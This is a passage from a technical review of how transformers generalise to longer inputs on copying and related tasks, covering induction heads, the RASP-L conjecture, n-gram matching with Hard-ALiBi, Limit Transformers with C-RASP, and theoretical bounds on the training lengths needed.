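A model that sampled each token from these probabilities would copy the string correctly once in 60 attempts. Greedy decoding also fails, because after the second `a` the most likely next token is `b`, which is wrong.

The head matches tokens correctly here, but it has no record of which `a` the model has reached. Copying by distance would avoid this problem, but it requires the string's length. A transformer could also match more than one token. In the source, the pair `b a` occurs once, just before `a`, and `a a` occurs once, just before SEP. `SEP a` can match `SOS a`, which comes just before `b`. A two-token match therefore copies this string perfectly, though it fails on strings that repeat a pair.

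### The same training, opposite results

Zhou and colleagues ran both copy tasks on transformers with six layers, eight heads, a width of 512 and learned position vectors. They trained each model for 100,000 steps on newly generated batches of 128 sequences, so that it could not memorise a fixed set. Training lengths varied uniformly from 1 to a maximum, and they repeated the experiment with several maximum lengths. They tested every model on strings of exactly 50 symbols and reported the median exact-match accuracy of 20 random seeds. They chose the hyperparameters to fit the training set, not to do well on longer strings.

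With a maximum training length of 40, the models perfectly copied strings of 50 unique symbols. On strings built from only two symbols, they failed completely at length 50, whatever the maximum training length. The failure is more informative than the success because, with a maximum of 40, the test strings were only ten symbols longer than the longest training strings. A procedure that fails after so small an increase is clearly tied to the training lengths, whereas perfect copying at 50 is little evidence of how the models would do at 150.

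The mix of training lengths also matters. Zhou and colleagues tested models on a counting task, where the model receives two numbers and must list every number from the first to the second. Models trained on a single sequence length did not generalise at all. Models trained on lengths from 1 up to a maximum counted almost perfectly to about twice that maximum, and those with a maximum of 60 or more were nearly perfect up to 150, the longest length tested.

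Training on a single string length can keep a model from learning to copy strings of other lengths. If every string has 30 symbols, the rule "output the symbol 30 places back" fits every training example but fails at any other length. That rule no longer fits when the training strings vary in length. How much variety a model needs depends on the task. When the task was to name the most frequent symbol in a string, models trained on strings of at most 10 symbols still reached a median accuracy of 50% on strings of 60.

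### Tasks as short programs

Zhou and colleagues explain these results with RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP, a small programming language, in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A RASP program reads a sequence and returns a sequence of the same length. For a model that generates text, the last element of the output is the prediction for the next token.

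RASP-L has two main kinds of operation. Elementwise operations change each position separately, as a transformer's feed-forward network does. The `kqv` operation imitates an attention head. It compares the query at each position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, using a yes-or-no test such as "equal", then takes the average, maximum or minimum of the values at the positions that pass. Programs cannot contain loops or branches, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and each line of a program compiles into at most one layer. Repetition is possible only through token-by-token generation.

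RASP-L restricts RASP in ways meant to remove programs that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. Ordinary values must be small whole numbers. Position numbers have their own type, and a program can compare two of them or move one place forward or back, but it cannot add, subtract or halve them. The rule exists because position vectors that support such arithmetic at length 20 may not support it at length 50.

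In RASP-L, unique copy takes a single call to a library function, `induct`, which finds the first earlier occurrence of the current token and returns the token after it. On `a b a a`, this program outputs `a b a b a b` without end, because `a` always leads to `b` and `b` always leads back to `a`. Copying by position would require subtracting the string's length from the current position, which RASP-L does not allow.

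From this contrast Zhou and colleagues drew the RASP-Generalization Conjecture. A transformer that has fully learned its training distribution is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer can compute the correct next token at every input length.
- The computation can be written in RASP-L.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them while failing on longer inputs.

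The conjecture is based on a simple model of learning in which a transformer tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict which tasks transformers will generalise on, and do not claim that the trained weights resemble the compiled program.

The best evidence from Zhou and colleagues comes from changing the format of addition problems. In the ordinary format, all 20 runs scored about 0% on problems slightly longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues put a marker before every digit, so that `5 4 + 3 7` became `a 5 b 4 + a 3 b 7`. Digits repeat, but no marker occurs twice within a number, so an induction head can use the markers to match the digits that belong together. They also had the model write the answer from the last digit to the first, which makes carrying easier. With both changes, most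 runs that trained on more than 40 digits solved 50-digit sums perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. The markers remove the same ambiguity that repeated tokens cause in copying tasks.

The weak point of the conjecture is the claim that a task has no short program. Zhou and colleagues found none for repeated copy, and *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) also lists copying among the tasks with no known RASP-L program for predicting the next token. Its approach is instead to run the same transformer block n times for a string of n symbols. Each pass only has to shift the sequence one place to the right, a step that does not depend on n.

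The published rules nevertheless seem to allow a short program for repeated copy. In the format where a START marker opens both the source and the copy, the program first counts the START markers so far at each position. It then counts the positions, up to and including the current one, that have the same START count. This numbers the tokens 1, 2, 3 and so on within the source and again within the copy. Finally, it finds an earlier token whose number is one higher than the current token's and outputs it. For `START a b a a END START`, the last token has number 1, so the program outputs token 2, which is `a`. The next lookups return `b`, `a`, `a` and END.

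Every step of the program is a comparison or a move of one place. RASP-L does not let a program compare numbers from two separate counts, but each comparison here stays within one count. If RASP-L allows the program, the conjecture predicts success on a task where the experiments show complete failure. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not capture the restriction they intended, and they leave a full formal version to later work. C-RASP, a small formal language of counting operations, avoids this problem because its programs can compare two counts only at the same position, so they cannot match a number in the copy to one in the source. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for this kind of question.

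### A test on generated programs

Zhou and colleagues chose their tasks by hand. They avoided random programs because the results would depend heavily on the sampling method, and a carelessly generated program is likely to output 0 for every input. Cheng's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Washington, *Beyond Memorization*, tested a broader range of programs.

Cheng's software combined RASP-L functions into expressions up to seven levels deep and kept only the shortest of those with identical outputs. This produced 1,382 tasks. Cheng kept at most 30 per depth, favouring tasks with varied outputs, and trained six-layer transformers on the resulting 137. Every input was a binary string, and every output had the same length as its input.

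The models were almost perfect on what the thesis treats as training lengths but scored close to zero on longer strings at every depth. In 13% of cases they produced the right content but did not stop. When Cheng trained models without end tokens and cut their output at the true length, accuracy on long strings rose only for tasks of depth six, whose outputs often consisted of one symbol repeated many times.

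A separate test on Mode, the task of naming the most frequent symbol, shows how much the output format matters. The answer is a single token in the version Zhou and colleagues used, but Cheng's version requires the model to write the answer once for every input symbol.

| Version of Mode | Length 1–10 | Length 41–50 | Length 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token answer | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Answer repeated to input length | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
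| Repeated answer, true length supplied | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The model finds the most frequent symbol in long strings either way, but it cannot count how many times to write that symbol. This is the best-supported result in the thesis, and it agrees with the earlier work on end tokens. The first row also reproduces one of the successes Zhou and colleagues reported.

Cheng concludes that the evidence does not support the conjecture. However, the design does not really test it, because the conjecture concerns programs that predict the next token, whereas the generated programs map a whole input to a whole output. A language model trained on such pairs has to produce the output one symbol at a time, so it must also keep track of its place in a binary string. The simplest program in the thesis returns its input, but as a language-modelling task this is copying with repeated tokens, which Zhou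 and colleagues had already classed as hard. Cheng lists the lack of next-token programs as a limitation. Zhou and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, and the generator had no general way to produce them. The generator's attention also lets a position use later inputs, which the causal form of RASP-L does not allow.

Other details make the zeros hard to interpret. The thesis gives the training lengths as 21 to 30 in one chapter, but in the next it reports near-perfect accuracy below 20 and near-zero accuracy from 21 to 30. If the models did train on lengths of 21 to 30, they had not learned the tasks. Each model trained on a fixed set of 10,000 examples for 30,000 steps with a batch size of 64, or about 190 passes through the same data, whereas Zhou and colleagues generated new examples throughout training. Cheng used a learning rate of 0.001 for every task, ten times the rate at which Zhou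 and colleagues started training on copying.

To test whether induction heads explained the failures, Cheng inserted a unique English word as an anchor for every symbol, so that a model could find its place by matching the anchor. Accuracy on long strings did not improve, which Cheng took as evidence that induction heads were not the key factor. The anchors resemble the markers that helped with addition, but they only help a model find a position, and many of the generated tasks also require some calculation over the whole string. Cheng also found cases in which an attention head matched the right token but the model still predicted the wrong successor. Even an intact induction head should make this error on binary strings, because the same token can have different successors, as `a` does in `a b a a`.

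The thesis shows that the existence of a short RASP-L program for a whole output is a poor predictor of whether a language model will generalise. This warning is useful because readers can easily take the conjecture to be about whole outputs. A fair test of the conjecture would generate next-token programs at random and train on a wide range of lengths.

### Matching several tokens at once

The two-token match that copied `a b a a` extends to any number of tokens. A model can look up the last n tokens it wrote, called an n-gram, instead of only the last one. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy this way and then tested whether trained models do.

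In their construction, the first layer stores at each position a record, or hash, of the n tokens before it. The second layer attends to the position whose record matches the last n tokens of the sequence so far and outputs the token there. This is the induction circuit, except that it matches n tokens instead of one.

To build the label, the first layer has to read tokens at exact distances. Jelassi and colleagues designed a positional encoding for this, Hard-ALiBi. Some heads have a window of m tokens. The encoding adds minus infinity to the attention score of anything further back, which gives it zero weight, and leaves the scores inside the window unchanged. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the window outputs the average A(m) of the last m token vectors. The vector of the token exactly t places back from position i is then

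x(i − t) = (t + 1) · A(t + 1) − t · A(t).

For example, three times the average of the last three tokens is their sum, and twice the average of the last two is the sum of those two. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives the token two places back. The windows depend only on distance, so the calculation is the same at position 20 and position 2,000. The remaining heads have no window or positional encoding and can attend to the whole source.

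The first n symbols of the copy must be handled separately because they have too few predecessors to form a full n-gram. The construction puts matching flags on the first n positions after the opening marker and the first n after the copy marker, and gives these flags enough weight to override any match between tokens. The model then copies the first n symbols by position and the rest by content.

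This procedure copies a string perfectly if no n-gram in it repeats. Its error rate on random strings is therefore at most the probability that an n-gram repeats. Jelassi and colleagues prove that this probability is below L²/kⁿ for a string of L symbols drawn uniformly from an alphabet of k.

### How often n-grams recur

A direct estimate of the number of repeats is about half that bound. A string of length L has roughly L²/2 pairs of positions where an n-gram can start. In a random string, the n-grams at two given positions match with probability 1/kⁿ, so the expected number of repeated pairs is about L²/(2kⁿ). If this number is small, it is also roughly the probability that the string contains any repeat.

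| Alphabet | n | L = 50 | L = 150 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 letters | 1 | 48 | 433 | 19,231 |
| 26 letters | 3 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 28 |
| 26 letters | 4 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| 26 letters | 5 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 2 symbols | 5 | 39 | 352 | 15,625 |
| 2 symbols | 10 | 1.2 | 11 | 488 |
| 2 symbols | 15 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 15 |
| 2 symbols | 20 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

With 26 letters, a one-token match is too ambiguous to work even at length 50, where about 48 pairs of positions hold the same letter. Matching four tokens removes almost every ambiguity at that length. At length 1,000, however, only about a third of strings have no repeated 4-gram, while about 96% have no repeated 5-gram, so a model that matches four tokens usually fails and one that matches five usually succeeds. The division into unique and repeated copy is therefore too coarse, because a random string of letters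 contains plenty of repeated letters but hardly any repeated runs of five.

### From 50 tokens to 1,000

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers of about 160 million weights on random strings of up to 50 letters, drawn from the 26-letter alphabet, and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Each training sequence held several examples in 420 tokens, so the longest test inputs were far longer than any context the models had seen. They compared RoPE, ALiBi, NoPE and Hard-ALiBi by exact-match accuracy.

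Every model eventually learned to copy at the training lengths. On longer strings, the transformers with ALiBi or NoPE lost accuracy gradually and did much better than those with RoPE. Hard-ALiBi was almost perfect at lengths up to 1,000. The comparison is not entirely even, because Jelassi and colleagues tried 2 to 10 windowed heads for Hard-ALiBi and kept the best number, six, but did no such search for the other encodings.

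They then checked whether the Hard-ALiBi model matched n-grams. In each test string they replaced one n-gram with a copy of another from the same string, so that a model matching only n tokens would find two candidates. Accuracy stayed about the same for duplicates of up to four tokens and fell for duplicates of five or more. The model's accuracy at different lengths also closely followed that of an ideal 5-gram matcher. These results fit the estimate above that 5-gram matching copies about 96% of 1,000-letter strings.

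Only about 0.3% of random 50-letter strings contain a repeated 4-gram, so the model would have scored almost the same in training if it had matched four tokens instead of five. It would then have failed on most strings of 1,000 letters. The result at 1,000 letters therefore depends partly on how many tokens the model matches, which training did not determine.

The experiment also included an LSTM and Mamba, a newer design that can process a training sequence in parallel. Both have a fixed-size state, and their accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 tokens. Jelassi and colleagues prove that any such model fails on more than half of random strings of L letters from a k-letter alphabet if its state holds fewer than L · log₂(k) − 1 bits. For 1,000 letters from a 26-letter alphabet, this is about 4,700 bits.

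Memory size is unlikely to explain a failure just beyond length 50, though, because a state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits, enough in principle for about 6,800 letters. More likely, the models learned a way of storing and reading back strings that worked only at the training lengths. The LSTM comparison is weaker than the Mamba one. Large LSTMs were hard to train, so the ones tested had only about 40 million weights and needed 300 epochs of training instead of 15.

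A lookup task separates storing the string from finding the match. The model receives a string and an n-gram from it, and must return the tokens that followed the n-gram. This is a longer form of induction-style retrieval. All models were trained on strings of up to 30 tokens. When the n-gram came after the string, the model had to store the whole string, and transformers lost only a little accuracy up to length 100 while Mamba and the LSTM did poorly. When the n-gram came first, the model could search for it while reading and ignore the rest of the string. Mamba and the LSTM then generalised perfectly and beat the transformers with NoPE and ALiBi, though not Hard-ALiBi. Mamba and the LSTM, which have a fixed-size state, can therefore match tokens over long inputs, but they struggle with copying because they have to store the entire string.

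In the table, n-gram matching looks much less favourable for two-symbol strings. To keep the expected number of repeats below 0.05, a model has to match 15 tokens at length 50 and 18 at length 150. Training on strings of up to 50 symbols does not teach it to match the extra three tokens. Less random strings are harder still. In a string of fifty `a`s followed by one `b`, a model cannot determine when to write the `b` from a match shorter than 50 tokens. Later work tested Hard-ALiBi on such repetitive strings. No fixed n is enough for every string, which fits the proof by Huang and colleagues that copying arbitrary strings lies outside the class of tasks for which their theory guarantees length generalisation.

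## A theory of which copying tasks generalise (2024–2026)

The RASP-L conjecture fitted the copying results, but its rules were never fully formal, so nobody could prove that a task had no RASP-L program. Huang and colleagues formalised the idea as a theorem about an idealised learner. They prove that the theorem guarantees length generalisation for the function that an induction head computes, but not for copying arbitrary strings.

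### The idealised learner

The learner chooses a transformer at each of a series of increasing context sizes n. It chooses from all causal transformers that have room for n tokens and reproduce the target function on every input of up to n/2 tokens, and takes one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest achievable. Length generalisation means that this transformer is also correct on inputs of n/2 to n tokens.

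The complexity measure adds up the number of layers and heads, the precision of the parameters in bits, the size of the weights, and the ranks of the value matrices (the number of independent directions each matrix can write in). It also includes the penalty on attention scores between pairs of position vectors.

The theory does not penalise width, because width has to grow with n under learned absolute positional encodings (APE). Each position needs its own vector, and only finitely many different vectors exist at a fixed width and precision.

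Huang and colleagues also require the position vectors to affect the computation only through the distance between positions, so that the algorithm is the same wherever the input starts. Ordinary training does not enforce this, though they found it approximately true in small trained models. Without this requirement, they can construct a network that is correct up to length n/2 but fails on longer inputs.

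### Limit Transformers

The learner returns a different transformer for each n, possibly wider each time. To say that they all run the same algorithm, Huang and colleagues define a single object that works at every length, the Limit Transformer. It has fixed width, fixed precision and an unlimited context. Its attention score has an extra term:

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) + φ(i, j)

Here φ can be any function of the two positions. It replaces the increasingly wide position vectors of real transformers. Limit Transformers exist only for proofs, so nobody trains them.

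Two conditions restrict its use of position:

- **Periodic:** the position vectors repeat after some fixed number of places, so they can encode whether a position is odd or even but not whether it is the 57th.
- **Local:** φ depends only on the distance between the two positions and is zero beyond some fixed distance. It can express "one position back" or "at most five back", but not "n positions back" for a string of any length n.

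Both conditions follow from the complexity measure. Positional information that passes through a value matrix of limited rank can distinguish only a limited number of positions, so it must eventually repeat. Scores between position vectors have no rank limit, but at fixed precision a non-zero score can't be arbitrarily small. So if the sum of the squared scores stays bounded, only finitely many distances can have a non-zero score.

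According to the theorem, a periodic and local Limit Transformer can express the target function if and only if the learner's complexity stays bounded and, for all n beyond some threshold N₀, every transformer the learner returns is correct at all lengths up to n. The proof uses the fact that there are only finitely many periodic and local Limit Transformers, and hence finitely many algorithms, below any given complexity. Each wrong algorithm first fails on a string of some finite length, so once n/2 exceeds all of these lengths, the training data rule out every wrong algorithm.

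The result for NoPE is the same with the position vectors and φ set to zero.

The theorem rules out copying by jumping back n places. A model that copies this way needs non-zero scores at ever greater distances, so its complexity grows with the length of the string. But copying by content needs only the step from each token to the one before it.

### Unique copy as a program

The target function for an induction head is the frequency with which each token followed earlier matches of the current one:

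f(i, σ) = #{k < i : x(k) = x(i) and x(k+1) = σ} / #{k < i : x(k) = x(i)}

A Limit Transformer computes it with one head in each of two layers. In the first layer, φ is 1 for the position just before and 0 elsewhere, which gives a previous-token head. The second layer matches the current token against the resulting labels. The logarithmic scaling of scores helps the matching position outweigh all the others combined. With a scaled score of 2 log N on the match and 0 elsewhere, the match has N² times the weight of any other position, so N others together take about 1/N of the attention.

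To show that a task falls under the theorem, it is usually easier to write a program than to construct a Limit Transformer. Huang and colleagues use the language C-RASP, and prove that a periodic and local Limit Transformer can run any C-RASP program whose positional relations are periodic or local. C-RASP programs compute true-or-false values and counts at each position. A true-or-false value comes from the token there, from comparing two counts, or from combining other such values with "and" and "not". The operation #[j ≤ i] P(j) counts the positions up to i at which P is true, and a positional relation can restrict which positions it includes. Programs can also add and subtract counts.

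Here is the part of the unique-copy program that decides whether the next token should be `c`:

```
PRED_a(i)  :=  #[j ≤ i, j = i−1] (token j is a)  ≥ 1
SEEN_ac(i) :=  #[j ≤ i] (token j is c, and PRED_a(j))  ≥ 1
NEXT_c(i)  :=  (token i is a, and SEEN_ac(i))
               or (token i is b, and SEEN_bc(i))
               or ... one line for each symbol
```

The first line is the previous-token head. It counts over a single position, so its value is 1 if the previous token is `a` and 0 otherwise. The second line checks whether the pair `a c` has occurred so far. The third checks whether `c` has ever followed the current token.

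In the sequence `# a c b # a`, the same marker stands before the source and before the copy. The latest token is `a`. PRED_a is true at the position of `c`, so SEEN_ac is true and the program outputs `c`. No other NEXT value is true, because nothing else has followed `a`. After `c` the program outputs `b`, and after `b` it outputs the marker, which ends the copy. The copy also starts correctly, because `a` followed the first marker and the program therefore outputs `a` after the second.

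On a string with repeats, several NEXT values can be true at once, and nothing in the program chooses between them.

The program needs the relation j = i−1, and Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program without positional relations can do the same task. Any such program for strings of `a` and `b` could be turned into one that detects whether `bb` occurs anywhere in a string. An older result in mathematical logic rules that out, because it shows that counting alone can determine whether an `a` came before a `b`, but not whether two `b`s are adjacent. The theory therefore predicts that models with APE generalise on unique copy and models with NoPE do not.

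This is compatible with the construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues, in which a NoPE transformer recovers its position t from the attention weight 1/t, because that construction does not work at every length. A feed-forward network with fixed weights has a maximum output for inputs between 0 and 1, so it cannot return t for every t.

### Strings that cannot outgrow their alphabet

A theorem about sufficiently long inputs is hard to apply to unique copy. Symbols can't repeat, so with 150 symbols no string can be longer than 150, and the number of possible inputs is finite. Beyond that length, the learner would have seen every possible input, and the guarantee would cover no new ones.

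Huang and colleagues offer two ways round this. One is to treat unique copy as a special case of f. The induction-head function is defined on strings of any length, repeats included, and on a string without repeats it happens to give the successor with probability 1. The other is to let the copying continue for ever:

`SOS a c b SEP a c b SEP a c b SEP ...`

The source is still short, but the sequence can now be arbitrarily long, and predicting each next token takes the same two heads.

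Both are legitimate, but neither quite matches the task in the experiments, where the source grows from 50 to 150 symbols and every string brings in new symbols. The program above also scales poorly with alphabet size, because it has one SEEN value for each pair of symbols, or 22,500 for an alphabet of 150. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* describes a more recent extension, C\*-RASP, which has its own generalisation guarantee and covers vocabularies that grow with length, making it a closer match for unique copy as researchers test it.

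### Two proofs against copying arbitrary strings

The first proof bounds how much information can pass from the source to the copy. Suppose Alice holds the first N tokens of an input and Bob holds the next N. Bob wants to compute everything the transformer computes at his positions, which normally requires all of Alice's tokens. Huang and colleagues prove that for a periodic and local Limit Transformer, Alice needs to send only about C log N bits, where C depends on the transformer but not on N.

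At fixed precision, Alice's keys take only a limited number of different values, whatever the length of her half. Any query of Bob's gives the same weight to all positions with the same key, except for a few close enough to the boundary for φ to matter. Bob therefore doesn't need to know where the other positions are. For each distinct key, Alice sends the number of positions that have it and the sum of their value vectors. Each of these takes on the order of log N bits, and she does the same for every head in every layer.

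For an induction head on two symbols, this amounts to a small table of how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurred. The strings `a a b a` and `a b a a` give the same table, because both contain the pairs `a a`, `a b` and `b a` once each. They also both begin and end with `a`. Bob can't tell from the table alone which string he should copy.

Longer matches make the table bigger, but the same limit applies at a greater length. There are 2^N binary strings of length N, but a message of C log₂ N bits can have only N^C different values. For any fixed C, 2^N exceeds N^C once N is large enough, so two different strings produce the same message and Bob copies at least one of them wrongly. The proof also covers binary addition, since adding zero to a number means copying it.

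The length at which the limit takes effect depends on C. If C were 100, it would be around 1,000 symbols, so the failures that Zhou and colleagues saw on two-symbol strings at length 50 came much too early for a shortage of bits to explain. The proof rules out a single algorithm for all lengths, but it doesn't determine how far a particular model could get with a procedure that works only up to some length.

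It is also silent on the role of repetition, as Huang and colleagues point out, so they give a second argument that depends on it. Suppose a string contains a `b`, then a long run of a filler symbol `e`, then another `b`:

`SOS a b e e e e b a SEP a b e e e e`

The next token should be `b`. A program whose positional relations reach back three places has only the preceding `e e e` to match, and the source contains that sequence twice, followed once by `e` and once by `b`. Any fixed reach fails in the same way when the run of `e`s is long enough. To be correct in general, a program would have to determine whether two `b`s have only filler between them. Huang and colleagues use the same older result about `bb` to prove that no C-RASP program with periodic and local relations can do that.

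This formalises the problem that long runs of one symbol cause for n-gram matching. The theorem requires an algorithm to work on every string, whereas the 1,000-letter test by Jelassi and colleagues used random strings. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on a task that is formally outside the class guaranteed to generalise.

### Eight tasks

Huang and colleagues tested the predictions on eight tasks, mostly ones that Zhou and colleagues had used, with training lengths up to 50 and a final test on lengths 101 to 150. Besides the two copying tasks there were:

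- **Binary majority:** name the more common of two symbols.
- **Interleaved majority:** the same for three binary strings woven into one.
- **Majority:** name the most frequent of 26 letters.
- **Sort:** write a list of distinct numbers in ascending order.
- **Parity:** decide whether a binary string has an even number of 1s.
- **Addition:** add two binary numbers.

The table shows the results for each task. If a program without positional relations solves a task, the theory predicts that transformers with NoPE will generalise on it. If a program with periodic and local relations solves it, the theory predicts the same for APE. The last column concerns AC0, a class of circuits often compared with transformers.

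| Task | Program without positional relations | Program with periodic and local relations | In AC0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary majority | yes | yes | no |
| Interleaved majority | none found | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |
| Sort | yes | yes | yes |
| Unique copy | impossible | yes | yes |
| Repeated copy | impossible | impossible | yes |
| Parity | impossible | impossible | no |
| Addition | impossible | impossible | yes |

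The results matched the two C-RASP columns. Models with APE generalised on the first five tasks and failed on the last three. Models with NoPE generalised on binary majority, majority and sort, none of which needs positions. To sort, for example, a model only has to find the smallest number larger than the one it wrote last.

AC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a moderate number of AND, OR and NOT gates, each of which may have any number of inputs. Using membership in AC0 to predict whether transformers generalise gives the right answer for only three of the eight tasks (sort, unique copy and parity). These circuits can't find a majority because that takes counting, but a head that spreads its attention evenly does a kind of counting by default. Copying is trivial for the circuits because each length has its own circuit, in which a wire can connect input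 17 directly to output 17. A transformer that must work at all lengths has no such wires, so it has to match each output to its input some other way, which is what makes copying hard.

Results on unique copy clearly matched the opposite predictions for APE and NoPE. Huang and colleagues examined the difference further with two variants in which the model copies only every second or every third symbol. The induction circuit still works, but it must take the label from two or three positions back instead of one. They considered a much wider range of configurations for NoPE, with up to five layers, than for APE, which always had two. The scores are exact-match accuracy, averaged over five runs that had mastered the training lengths.

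| Task | Encoding | Up to 50 | 51–100 | 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every symbol | APE | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| Copy every symbol | NoPE | 1.000 | 0.770 | 0.044 |
| Copy every second | APE | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.977 |
| Copy every second | NoPE | 0.999 | 0.232 | 0.000 |
| Copy every third | APE | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Copy every third | NoPE | 1.000 | 0.116 | 0.000 |

After training on lengths up to 128, APE scored between 0.989 and 0.998 on lengths 257 to 384, while NoPE scored zero on all three tasks. NoPE did score 0.77 in the middle bin of the plain task, so those models had learned something that works beyond the training lengths but fails as the strings grow. A test that stopped at twice the training length would have shown partial success.

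The eight tasks are an easier test of the theory than they seem, because Huang and colleagues chose tasks for which they could determine whether a C-RASP program exists, and earlier work had already shown how most of them turn out. A set of 17 simple languages from a 2020 benchmark is more convincing, because nobody had a good explanation of why transformers generalised on some and not on others. Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Models with APE generalised on exactly those 13. One of the four failures was the task of deciding whether the last non-filler symbol in a string is a particular one. This is easy for a recurrent network, which only has to remember one symbol, but it poses the same problem for a transformer as the run of `e`s.

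### What the theorem leaves out

The learner is given every input up to length n/2 and finds a simplest transformer that fits them all perfectly. Real training uses a sample of inputs and updates the weights by gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to end near a simplest solution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the extension to realistic training for later work.

The theory's negative results are weaker than its positive ones. If a task has no periodic and local Limit Transformer, complexity must grow without limit, but the learner might still generalise from length n/2 to length n. Huang and colleagues prove only that it fails if the test lengths are allowed to grow far enough beyond the training lengths. The complete failures on repeated copy are therefore consistent with the theory but do not strictly follow from it.

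The theorem also covers only learned APE and NoPE, not RoPE or ALiBi. Most earlier comparisons included RoPE and ALiBi, which are far more common in large models than learned APE.

For an experimenter, the theorem's most frustrating omission is the size of the threshold N₀. The theorem guarantees that some finite training length is enough for unique copy, but it does not give an estimate of that length.

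### How long the training strings must be

The threshold depends on the length of the shortest string on which two different algorithms give different answers. Suppose one program accepts a binary string if it has at least as many 1s as 0s, and another accepts it if 101 times the number of 1s is at least 100 times the number of 0s. The shortest strings on which they differ have 201 symbols, with a hundred 1s and a hundred and one 0s. No number of shorter strings would be enough to learn which program is correct.

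Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, define the length complexity of a class of functions as the shortest training length that lets a learner identify any function up to a given complexity, if the learner always picks the simplest function that fits. They prove that an upper bound on this length is computable if and only if an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions in the class represent the same function. For one-layer C-RASP programs, they show that a length on the order of T² is enough, where T is the size of the largest constants in the program. For a restricted kind of two-layer program with K heads, the exponent of T grows with K.

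In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no computable limit exists for the general two-layer case, C-RASP programs with two levels of counting. Their proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a procedure to decide whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists. For any such equation, Yang and colleagues construct a program that accepts a string only if the numbers of its various symbols solve the equation, so the program accepts nothing exactly when the equation has no solution. A procedure that could always tell whether two programs accept the same strings could compare this program with one that rejects everything, and so solve Hilbert's problem.

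There are finitely many programs of any given size, so some training length suffices for all of them. But that length grows faster than any computable function of the size, so no algorithm can calculate it. The unique-copy program has two levels of counting, which puts it in the same broad class, but the result is about the worst programs in that class and doesn't imply that unique copy is one of them.

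Yang and colleagues also prove that for a smaller class, C-RASP₊, strings of length exponential in the program's size are enough for length generalisation, and that some programs need strings that long. C-RASP₊ has the same power as transformers that do all their arithmetic at a fixed precision.

| Class of functions | Training length that suffices | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata with c states | 2c − 2 | Chen and colleagues |
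| One-layer C-RASP, constants up to T | on the order of T² | Chen and colleagues |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP, K heads | T to a power that grows with K | Chen and colleagues |
| C-RASP with two or more levels of counting | no computable limit | Yang and colleagues |
| C-RASP₊ and fixed-precision transformers | exponential in program size | Yang and colleagues |

All of these results assume that the learner sees every string up to the given length. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) drop that assumption in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* and ask how many strings a learner needs as well as how long they must be. They study fixed-precision transformers with any number of layers. Such a transformer can detect that a certain kind of token has occurred, and that information stays available for the rest of the string. Its state can therefore only move forward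 through a limited number of stages.

The same is true of two transformers that run on the same string, such as the one that defines the task and the one that is learning it. If their joint state can advance at most C times, any disagreement between them appears on some string of at most C symbols, because every symbol that doesn't advance the state can be left out. So if they agree on all strings up to length C, they also agree on all longer strings.

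In a random string, some symbols usually fail to advance the state, so the number of training strings needed depends on their length. With an alphabet of s symbols, each random symbol advances the state with probability at least 1/s. The probability that a string of exactly C symbols makes all C advances can be as low as 1/s^C. At s × C symbols, at least half of the strings make them. For s = 5 and C = 10, using strings of 50 symbols instead of 10 cuts the number needed for the same guarantee by a factor of almost five million. Even longer strings can reduce it by at most another factor of two. Strings shorter than C give no guarantee, however many the learner sees.

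Yang and colleagues cite a similar, older result on addition. Models with 50 million to 3 billion weights, trained on 15-digit sums, could not add 20-digit numbers, but models trained on 30-digit sums could add 60-digit numbers. Adding data beyond a certain amount made little difference.

Henry and colleagues tested their predictions on three families of tasks, including an induction-head task. At every position, the model must mark all the symbols that have followed the current one so far, which is what the NEXT values in the unique-copy program compute. The alphabet has 5 to 8 symbols. The task is easier to score than copying because a repeated symbol adds another correct mark. To make the circuit possible, the theory includes some heads that attend only to a few recent positions, which supply the previous-token step.

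The experiments used ordinary transformers trained with gradient descent and kept only the runs that got every training example right. Larger alphabets required longer training strings and more of them. On the seven-symbol version, with test strings five times as long as those in training, longer training strings substantially reduced the number of examples the model needed. This is likely because seven symbols make 49 possible pairs, and a random string must be roughly 220 symbols long to contain them all. Model size made little difference, although it plays a role in the theory.

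The limits on training length are not useful as numerical values, and Henry and colleagues claim only that their general shape is right. One of the two formulas for C raises the number of representable values to a power that grows with the width of each head. For 32-bit arithmetic and heads of width 64, it gives a length of more than 10^600 symbols. The other formula also depends on the precision. Henry and colleagues expect ALiBi to behave much like their short-range heads, but RoPE remains hard to fit into the framework.

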